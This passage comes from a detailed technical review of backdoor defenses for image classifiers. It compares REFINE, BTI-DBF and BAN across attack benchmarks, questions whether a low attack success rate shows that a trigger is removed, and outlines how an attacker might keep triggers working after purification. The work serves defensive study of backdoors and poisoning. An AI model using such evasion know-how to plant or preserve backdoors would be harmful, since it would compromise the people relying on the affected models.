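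Even when $\alpha$ is small, the theorem is false as stated. If the data are one cat photo and one dog photo, equally likely, and the transformation swaps them, the features have the same distribution before and after, so $W_1$ is zero. Since $\alpha$ is 2, the bound is also zero, yet both outputs have changed. The proof mistakenly treats the classes whose probabilities change most as fixed, although they differ from one pair of images to the next.

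A simpler bound does hold, because softmax never increases the distance between two sets of scores. The average change in output is therefore at most the average distance that each image's own scores move. This bound explains why very mild changes fail, but whether strong changes remove backdoors has to be tested experimentally. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that REFINE's effectiveness has no theoretical guarantee.

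### Results against other image transformations

The main tests used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on 50 ImageNet classes. The seven attacks were BadNets, Blended, WaNet, LC, PhysicalBA, BATT and Adaptive-Patch. PhysicalBA is a patch attack built to withstand physical changes to the image, BATT uses rotation to a particular angle as its trigger, and Adaptive-Patch plants its trigger so that triggered and clean images stay close together in feature space. The comparison included ShrinkPad, BDMAE and ZIP. ZIP blurs the image and restores it with a diffusion model (a kind of image generator). Each cell gives ASR in percent, first for CIFAR-10 and then for ImageNet.

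| Attack | No defense | ShrinkPad | BDMAE | ZIP | REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 / 99.55 | 13.37 / 2.65 | 3.18 / 3.51 | 19.06 / 11.43 | 0.78 / 1.81 |
| Blended | 100 / 98.93 | 5.94 / 24.53 | 84.80 / 96.08 | 3.72 / 92.98 | 1.73 / 1.11 |
| WaNet | 99.97 / 98.81 | 34.79 / 40.12 | 99.92 / 94.82 | 7.58 / 0.82 | 0.97 / 1.36 |
| PhysicalBA | 99.99 / 99.80 | 13.67 / 56.73 | 3.76 / 8.98 | 25.24 / 17.63 | 1.69 / 1.97 |
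| BATT | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 98.89 / 98.57 | 1.21 / 2.71 |
| LC | 95.95 / 80.96 | 9.61 / 0.86 | 4.62 / 10.65 | 90.08 / 77.02 | 0.80 / 0 |
| Adaptive-Patch | 97.17 / 93.20 | 9.34 / 6.37 | 10.30 / 69.40 | 78.49 / 94.57 | 0.81 / 1.48 |

REFINE kept ASR below 3% throughout. The other three defenses all failed on BATT, as one would expect, since shrinking, repainting or blurring a rotated image doesn't undo the rotation. On CIFAR-10, REFINE lowered BA by less than 3 points, compared with 4 to 7 for ShrinkPad and 9 to 15 for ZIP. BDMAE lowered BA by less than 4 points on CIFAR-10 but by 9 to 15 on ImageNet. With REFINE, BA on ImageNet rose for three attacks, by less than a point each, and fell for the other four, by as much as 4.5 points on PhysicalBA, although Chen and colleagues write that REFINE improved it.

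ASR stayed below 3.5% on three other architectures. One was a vision transformer (ViT), a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. REFINE raised its BA on CIFAR-10 from only 66–69% to 73–80%. REFINE does not change the ViT, so the U-Net must have been doing a good part of the classifying. Chen and colleagues credit the small gains on ImageNet to the extra depth from the U-Net, which fits this reading.

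### Does REFINE remove the trigger or rename its result?

The permutation accounts for most of the fall in ASR. When Chen and colleagues left it out, BA stayed within a percentage point of the undefended model, but ASR was between 63% and 99.5% on six of the seven attacks and 1.60% on the other, PhysicalBA. When they left out the contrastive loss instead, ASR stayed below 6%, but BA fell by up to 5 points.

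The paper attributes the result to the old conflict between removing triggers and preserving accuracy. Without the permutation, a U-Net can do well by copying the image, which also copies the trigger. The permutation ensures that a copy always leads to the wrong label, so the U-Net has to build a different image.

But the permutation would lower ASR even if the trigger survived. In the example above, a working trigger makes the model output "airplane", which the permutation turns into "cat". ASR counts only "airplane", so it would be zero even though every triggered photo had the wrong label. An ASR near 1% doesn't show that the trigger is gone either, because a model with a BA of 90% puts about 1% of images into any given wrong class by ordinary mistakes, if these are spread evenly. If the trigger survived, the attacker could no longer choose the label but could still cause errors at will,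 and could learn the new label by querying the model.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, makes a similar criticism of ASR for language models, where it checks for a single fixed output. For image classifiers, ASR doesn't measure accuracy on triggered images, which can be poor even when ASR is close to zero. In *SemPurify*, Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) applied BDMAE to a Blended attack on Imagenette, a ten-class image set. ASR was 0.68%, but the model classified only 42.71% of the triggered images correctly, compared with 79.52% of the clean ones.

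*REFINE* reports only BA and ASR in its tables. Its released code, as reproduced in the blog post *论文复现* ("paper reproduction"), also counts how often triggered images receive the renamed target label, but logs only the ordinary ASR. The evidence that REFINE destroys triggers is visual and comes from BadNets on CIFAR-10. Rewritten triggered images look much like rewritten clean ones, and their features overlap in a plot of one class. REFINE therefore likely does remove BadNets triggers, but Chen and colleagues show no comparable evidence for the other six attacks.

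The same gap affects their adaptive attack. The attacker knows about REFINE and fine-tunes the backdoored model together with a U-Net and a random permutation, hoping that the defender's REFINE will then change little. ASR with REFINE was still 0.98% on CIFAR-10 and 1.09% on ImageNet. The attack also lowered the undefended model's BA from 91.74% to 84.53% on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues attribute REFINE's success mostly to the defender's freedom to choose another permutation and train another U-Net. Ten classes allow more than 1.3 million permutations in which no class keeps its label, so the attacker is very unlikely to guess the right one. However, an attacker who wants any wrong answer only needs a trigger that still works after the U-Net transforms the image, and this test does not measure that.

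### Data and running time

Chen and colleagues assume that the defender has unlabeled images from the same distribution as the training data. They do not state how many they used in the main tests, but a separate BadNets test on CIFAR-10 suggests the answer:

| Share of CIFAR-10 training images | BA | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 92.31% | 100% |
| 100% | 91.20% | 0.86% |
| 80% | 90.22% | 1.05% |
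| 60% | 89.53% | 1.21% |
| 40% | 87.81% | 1.11% |
| 20% | 83.93% | 2.21% |

The main CIFAR-10 results probably used all 50,000 training images. BA fell by 0.8 points in the main test on BadNets, and the closest figure in the table is the 1.1-point drop with the full training set. With 80% of the images, BA fell by 2.1 points. Xu and colleagues used 2,500 images for BTI-DBF, though with correct labels. With 5,000 unlabeled images, REFINE still kept ASR below 3% on the four attacks tested, but BA dropped to between 78% and 80%.

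The images don't have to come from the original dataset. When Chen and colleagues trained the U-Net on CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes but a different distribution, BA was 88.39% and ASR was 1.40%. They suggest that generative models now make unlabeled images easy to obtain, but they didn't test REFINE on generated images.

Training REFINE took 36.7 minutes on an Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card, compared with 39.7 for BDMAE and 15.5 for BTI-DBF (P). This contradicts the REFINE paper's claim that the method has significantly lower overhead than inversion-based defenses. REFINE is trained only once, and classifying 10,000 images afterwards took 6.3 seconds.

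### A copy of the model loses most of the backdoors

Training the U-Net requires access to the model's internals, because the error signal must pass back through the model. For defenders who can see only the model's confidence scores, Chen and colleagues first use distillation, training a copy to reproduce those scores on unlabeled images. They then train REFINE on the copy and use the finished U-Net and permutation with the original. In their test, the original was a ResNet-50 and the copy a smaller ResNet-18. Each cell gives BA, then ASR, in percent.

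| Attack | Original, no defense | Copy, no defense | Original with REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 90.60 / 100 | 91.20 / 1.24 | 88.17 / 0.36 |
| Blended | 91.08 / 96.94 | 90.69 / 2.23 | 87.75 / 0.18 |
| WaNet | 91.50 / 99.93 | 90.92 / 99.84 | 87.44 / 0.04 |
| PhysicalBA | 93.61 / 100 | 92.21 / 2.56 | 89.84 / 2.23 |
| BATT | 93.24 / 99.89 | 92.76 / 4.30 | 89.21 / 3.72 |
| LC | 91.95 / 93.06 | 91.53 / 1.11 | 88.69 / 1.05 |
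| Adaptive-Patch | 90.15 / 100 | 90.36 / 1.57 | 87.91 / 0.44 |

The copy had lost six of the seven backdoors before REFINE was applied. Clean images contain no triggers, so the copy had little chance to learn what a trigger does. Its BA was also 2 to 4 points higher than that of the original with REFINE. For those six attacks, a defender would have done better to use the copy than to apply REFINE to the original.

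WaNet is the exception, and Chen and colleagues do not explain why its backdoor survived the copying. One failure in seven is a serious weakness because a defender doesn't know which attack to expect. REFINE did reduce WaNet's ASR to 0.04%, with the same uncertainty about what that figure means.

Still, the result weakens the case for REFINE wherever the defender can train a replacement. REFINE trains a new network for 150 passes over the defender's images, and anyone with enough images for that could probably distill a copy. The user Wang and colleagues had in mind, who has an uncommon task and no data for retraining, could not train REFINE either. REFINE may be most useful for a model that is too large or too expensive to copy well, but the published tests include no such model.

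### Tests by other groups

No outside group appears to have published a full retest of REFINE. Yu and colleagues cite it in their SemPurify paper (October 2026) but leave it out of their comparison because they assume the defender has no clean data. They object that images from the training distribution are rarely available in practice. *BDFirewall* (2025) and *Lite-BD* (2026) compare their own purification methods with ZIP and SampDetox, both diffusion-based, but not with REFINE.

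*论文复现*, from April 2025, is the closest thing to a replication. It reports running the released code against BadNets on CIFAR-10, where BA fell from 91.39% to 90.20% and ASR fell from 100% to 0.78%. Training took about 44 minutes on a newer graphics card. The published result is therefore reproducible for this attack, but the run used the same code and definition of ASR, so it cannot show whether triggered images received their correct labels.

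Other groups have retested the methods that REFINE outperformed, and their results differ widely. For ZIP against BadNets on CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues report an ASR of 19.06%, Yu and colleagues 0.90%, and *Lite-BD* 100%. For ShrinkPad against the same attack, the figures are 13.37%, 2.85% and 49.5%, in the same order. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) also reports that ShrinkPad's accuracy on triggered images varies substantially between attacks and datasets. Trigger size and model architecture differ between some of these tests and may explain part of the variation. The size of REFINE's lead in its own tables therefore does not reliably predict its lead in other tests.

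## Where the tests disagree: does inversion find the real trigger?

Both of Li's papers treat an accurate trigger as essential for purification. *Author Response (Reviewer pvdL)*, written for BTI-DBF, calls accurate inversion "the cornerstone" of defenses that clean inputs. *REFINE* argues that inversion is too unreliable to depend on. The main evidence is a retest of BTI-DBF (P), which failed against several attacks that it had stopped in 2024.

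### Two sets of results for one purifier

The table shows ASR after BTI-DBF (P) in each paper. Without a defense, ASR was above 80% in every case.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, BTI-DBF paper | CIFAR-10, REFINE paper | ImageNet subset, BTI-DBF paper | ImageNet subset, REFINE paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.23% | 5.60% | 7.90% | 6.17% |
| Blended | 1.00% | 61.52% | 1.41% | 97.67% |
| WaNet | 1.60% | 4.37% | 0.14% | 92.17% |
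| LC | 1.11% | 88.92% | not tested | 73.81% |

Li is a corresponding author of both papers, but *REFINE* does not mention the discrepancy. A simple mistake in running the code would probably have spoiled all the results, but the two papers roughly agree on BadNets and on WaNet for CIFAR-10. They also agree on these two attacks for three other architectures, where ASR stayed below 8% in both. On Blended, Xu and colleagues reported 4.52% for VGG-16, 5.21% for DenseNet-121 and 4.17% for a vision transformer, while *REFINE* reported 36.97%, 74.51% and 98.67%. The papers therefore disagree on particular attacks, most consistently on Blended.

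The two Blended attacks use different triggers. Both mix a faint pattern into the whole image at 10% strength, but the pattern was random Gaussian noise in the 2024 tests and a picture of Hello Kitty in the REFINE tests. This difference could matter a lot because a purifier learns to turn disturbed images back into clean ones, so it probably removes some noise whether or not it has seen the right trigger.

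An ablation in the BTI-DBF paper supports this explanation. Without the feature mask, inversion identified Blended's target label in only 42% of trials, yet the purifier still reduced ASR to 6.87%. So the good result on Gaussian noise is weak evidence that the purifier had learned the real trigger. Neither paper tested both patterns, but a cartoon is presumably harder to remove than noise because it has edges and patches of color, as ordinary photos do.

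The gap on the label-consistent attack (LC) is harder to explain. Both papers set the attack up similarly, with a small patch like the one they used for BadNets. The LC patch was 2 by 2 pixels in 2024 and 3 by 3 in the retest, but BTI-DBF (P) worked well against a 3-by-3 patch in the BadNets model. The same kind of patch survived purification in the LC model, which suggests that inversion went wrong there.

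The papers' WaNet experiments on ImageNet differ in the number of classes (100 and 50) and in how long the backdoored models were trained (300 and 150 passes over the data). Fewer classes should, if anything, make the defender's job easier. The effect of training length is unknown.

### Is the trigger or the purifier at fault?

The same retest also covers Neural Cleanse and Unicorn. Neither method has its own purifier, so Chen and colleagues trained BTI-DBF's purifier on the triggers they recovered. The columns below compare this kind of purifier when trained on triggers from each of the three methods. Each cell gives ASR in percent, first for CIFAR-10 and then for ImageNet.

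| Attack | Neural Cleanse trigger | Unicorn trigger | BTI-DBF trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 37.40 / 61.93 | 22.96 / 88.90 | 5.60 / 6.17 |
| Blended | 89.47 / 96.90 | 53.46 / 98.00 | 61.52 / 97.67 |
| WaNet | 6.24 / 91.80 | 6.67 / 94.86 | 4.37 / 92.17 |
| PhysicalBA | 52.36 / 98.74 | 41.04 / 56.26 | 9.53 / 7.60 |
| BATT | 5.88 / 0.65 | 0.87 / 41.86 | 4.80 / 6.94 |
| LC | 38.66 / 66.99 | 1.89 / 28.52 | 88.92 / 73.81 |
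| Adaptive-Patch | 31.49 / 91.92 | 9.59 / 90.13 | 45.99 / 93.35 |

The 37.40% for Neural Cleanse on BadNets doesn't contradict its developers' results, since they repaired the model rather than purifying its inputs. On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse's trigger helped more against WaNet's warping and BATT's rotation than against BadNets. This is odd because Neural Cleanse looks for a fixed patch, so its trigger should help most against BadNets and be useless against the other two. Part of the explanation is that the purifier trained on this trigger damaged images indiscriminately, lowering BA by 20 points on BATT and 7 on WaNet. Unicorn's 1.89% on LC also came with a 17-point loss in BA.

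In the WaNet row, all three triggers led to a good result on CIFAR-10 but an ASR above 90% on ImageNet. Three such different methods would be unlikely to succeed and fail together if the quality of the inversion decided the outcome. The purifier, or the way Chen and colleagues trained it, is a more likely cause. Neither paper reports training the purifier on the attacker's real trigger, which would test this explanation. If the purifier still failed, better inversion would not help.

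One possible reason for such failures is a setting in the released code. In the instructions from Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), the command for BTI-DBF (P) sets "pur_norm_bound" to 0.05. The name suggests a limit on how much the purifier may change an image, which the algorithm in the paper does not have. A purifier that can make only small changes might leave some triggers in place even if it had learned them correctly. This is only a guess, and it would not explain why the 2024 results were so much better if they came from the same code.

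### Pseudo-triggers

*REFINE* instead attributes failed inversions to pseudo-triggers, which exploit a natural weakness of the model rather than the backdoor. BTI-DBF's generator can produce one because it meets its objective whenever it greatly changes the features outside the mask without changing the image much or disturbing the benign features.

In Chen and colleagues' tests of BTI-DBF (P), the main problem was that the triggers survived. The results show little of the damage to images that the paper warns of. BA never fell by more than 4.5 points on CIFAR-10 with any of the four architectures, and it rose on some ImageNet models.

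There is good evidence that inversion methods in general find pseudo-triggers. A clean model has no real trigger, so any convincing trigger that a method recovers from it must be a pseudo-trigger. *BAN*, the paper on a rival detector, reports tests of several inversion methods on clean models. With its default settings, Unicorn recovered triggers that could force the target label in any model, so it classified every clean model as backdoored. With adjusted settings, it still flagged 6 of 20 clean ResNet-18 models and 8 of 20 clean DenseNet-121 models. Neural Cleanse flagged none of the 60 clean models in those CIFAR-10 tests.

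BTI-DBF flagged none of 20 clean CIFAR-10 models and none of 10 clean models trained on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photos in 200 classes. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, it flagged 3 of 10 clean models. The 2024 paper had no such test, because every model in its inversion trials had a backdoor. The clean-model results suggest that pseudo-triggers are a moderate problem for BTI-DBF and may become more common with large images.

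It is less clear that pseudo-triggers caused the failure on Blended. The direct evidence is a set of pictures in which the recovered pattern doesn't look like Hello Kitty. But a backdoor often responds to patterns other than the attacker's exact trigger, and Xu and colleagues noted that a recovered trigger may have the wrong colors because networks don't learn the specific color. They therefore compared triggers by distance in feature space (FD) rather than by pixels.

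FD does not reliably show whether a method has found the target label. On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse had an FD of 0.09 for both LC and IAD, but it identified the target label in every LC trial and in only 18% of the IAD trials. Xu and colleagues noticed such cases and left the explanation to future work. *REFINE* does not report the detection success rate (DSR) for its retest, though it would have been useful. If BTI-DBF still found the target label for the Hello Kitty model, it probably recovered part of the backdoor; if it didn't, the case for a pseudo-trigger is much stronger.

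Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint in *DISTIL*, which also presents a new inversion method. They write that inversion methods typically search the full pixel space under specific assumptions and offer no assurances about the result.

### A mask that keeps every feature

*BAN* attributes some of BTI-DBF's failures to its first step, where the objective doesn't penalize a large mask. The paper argues that the mask will therefore grow until it is all ones, which leaves the generator no suspect features to work on.

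The earlier toy model shows how this can happen. The cat score equals feature 1, the airplane score is 5 times feature 2, and feature 3 does nothing. Suppose now that clean cats don't activate feature 2, so a clean cat has features (4, 0, 0.1). With the correct mask (1, 0, 0), the kept features give a loss of 0.018. The leftover features give both classes a score of 0, for a loss of 0.693. The objective is the first loss minus the second, about −0.675. The mask (1, 1, 1) leaves no features over but gives the same two losses. The objective is therefore the same, and minimizing it doesn't favor the correct mask.

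BAN's developers add a penalty on the size of the mask:

$$\min_{m}\sum_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(h(g(x)\odot m),\,y\big)-L\big(h(g(x)\odot(1-m)),\,y\big)\Big]+\lambda_1|m|$$

If $\lambda_1$ is 0.1 in the toy case, the penalty is 0.1 for the correct mask and 0.3 for the full one. The totals are −0.575 and −0.375, so minimizing the total selects the correct mask.

This shows only that the mask can fill up. When clean cats activated feature 2 slightly, the correct mask scored best without a penalty. BAN acknowledges in an appendix that extremely strong backdoor features can prevent the collapse.

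The result also depends on the mask's starting values. If feature 2 is always zero on clean images, changing its mask value has no effect on the objective, so gradient descent leaves the value where it began. The algorithms in the BTI-DBF paper start every mask value at 0. In the toy case, the value for feature 1 would then rise to 1 and the other two would stay at 0, giving the correct mask. If all three values started at 1, the method would keep that incorrect mask.

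BAN's measurements on real networks show that the masks came close to full. The next table lists those measurements alongside the detection results for 20 backdoored ResNet-18 models per attack on CIFAR-10. BTI-DBF* is the version with the penalty. The last two columns show how far the average mask value fell short of 1.

| Attack | Detected by BTI-DBF | Detected by BTI-DBF* | Left out of mask, no penalty | Left out of mask, with penalty |
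|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 25% | 90% | 1.7% | 72.4% |
| Blended | 0% | 100% | 0.9% | 74.6% |
| WaNet | 35% | 90% | 6.0% | 9.7% |
| IAD | 95% | 100% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| BppAttack | 100% | 100% | 11.4% | 12.7% |

The penalty clearly helps with BadNets and Blended, the two attacks with the fullest masks. But BTI-DBF can also work with a nearly full mask. On IAD, the mask left out less than 4% and BTI-DBF still detected 19 of the 20 models, presumably because the remainder contained the right features. On WaNet, detection rose from 7 models to 18 with the penalty, although the mask changed only a little, so mask size cannot fully explain the results.

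The penalty also doesn't guarantee a clean separation. On BadNets with the penalty, the model could classify clean images about equally well from the kept features (a loss of 0.21) and from the leftover ones (0.26), so many benign features had evidently ended up on the suspect side. The result is also sensitive to the penalty's strength, $\lambda_1$. In one CIFAR-10 example with 8,192 features, the mask values added up to 7,898 at $\lambda_1=0.7$, 597 at 0.8 and 22 at 0.9. At 0.9, the loss on the kept features was 2.33, about the same as guessing at random among ten classes. BAN uses 0.75.

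BTI-DBF* was less reliable on other architectures. It detected between 70% and 100% of the backdoored VGG-16 and DenseNet-121 models, depending on the attack, and flagged 6 of 20 clean VGG-16 models as backdoored.

These detection rates are far lower than the DSR of 98% to 100% that Xu and colleagues reported for the same five attacks, but the two measures differ. For DSR, the target label only has to be the most common prediction on the generated images. Detection also requires that label to be common enough to be flagged as suspicious. If 30% of the generated images were classified as the target label and the rest were spread over the other nine classes, inversion would count as a success under DSR but might well fail to detect the backdoor.

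### Repair without inversion

BAN also retests BTI-DBF (U), the version that repairs the model, and here both papers use ASR. It adds a comparison missing from the BTI-DBF paper by fine-tuning the same models on clean images without any recovered trigger.

| Attack | BTI-DBF (U), own paper | BTI-DBF (U), BAN paper | Clean fine-tuning only, BAN paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.36% | 13.12% | 87.81% |
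| Blended | 7.92% | 100% | 99.99% |
| WaNet | 0.94% | 4.89% | 1.10% |
| IAD | 1.22% | 1.59% | 0.46% |
| BppAttack | 5.02% | 2.73% | 4.46% |

On WaNet, IAD and BppAttack, fine-tuning alone did about as well as BTI-DBF (U). A low ASR on these attacks is therefore weak evidence that inversion found the trigger, although they are the attacks on which BTI-DBF had its largest advantage in DSR. The backdoors in the 2024 models may have been harder to remove. NAD, a repair method built on fine-tuning, left BppAttack's ASR at 98.90% in those models.

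In the table, the recovered trigger made a large difference only for BadNets. *REFINE* also found that fine-tuning barely affects this backdoor, which still had an ASR of 91.67% afterwards.

The failure on Blended is troubling because *BAN* used Gaussian noise as the trigger, as the 2024 paper did, although at twice the strength. A Hello Kitty trigger therefore cannot explain the failure. Trigger size alone cannot explain it either, because BTI-DBF (U) removed the chessboard trigger in 2024, and both patterns cover the whole image. But the chessboard test reported only BA and ASR, and the WaNet results show that a low ASR can reveal little about whether inversion found the real trigger.

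BTI-DBF (U) also lowered BA on Tiny-ImageNet, from 58.32% to 39.49% on the WaNet model. Clean fine-tuning lowered it to 51.53% and removed the backdoor almost equally well. On a Swin vision transformer, BTI-DBF (U) left the BadNets ASR at 99.99%, while Xu and colleagues had reported 5.65% for a different vision transformer.

Some of these differences may come from the poisoning rate, the share of training images that carry the trigger. *BAN* measured how badly the model misclassified clean BadNets images using only the features outside the mask. The loss was 0.35 at a poisoning rate of 5%, 2.06 at 10% and 4.27 at 50%. At low rates, the suspect features hardly mislead the model, so a method that looks for misleading features has little to detect. BAN's main BadNets test used a 5% rate and the REFINE test used 10%, which may be why BTI-DBF did better on BadNets in the REFINE test. Xu and colleagues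 give no rate for their main tests and refer readers to the original attack papers. Low rates are more realistic, because even at 1% the backdoor worked 98.69% of the time.

All of these comparisons come from researchers promoting their own method, including the 2024 paper, which reported poor results for Unicorn and FeatureRE. Such researchers may be tempted to tune their own method carefully and run the others on default settings. The BAN paper did adjust the settings for FeatureRE, which failed even on BadNets with its defaults, and for Unicorn, but it ran BTI-DBF on its defaults. None of the three papers shows how much BTI-DBF's ASR varies across repeats of the same test, so some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

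Both retests used newly trained models. Other groups could run a fairer retest by applying the purifier and the repair to the 2024 models, which Xu and colleagues released together with the triggers.
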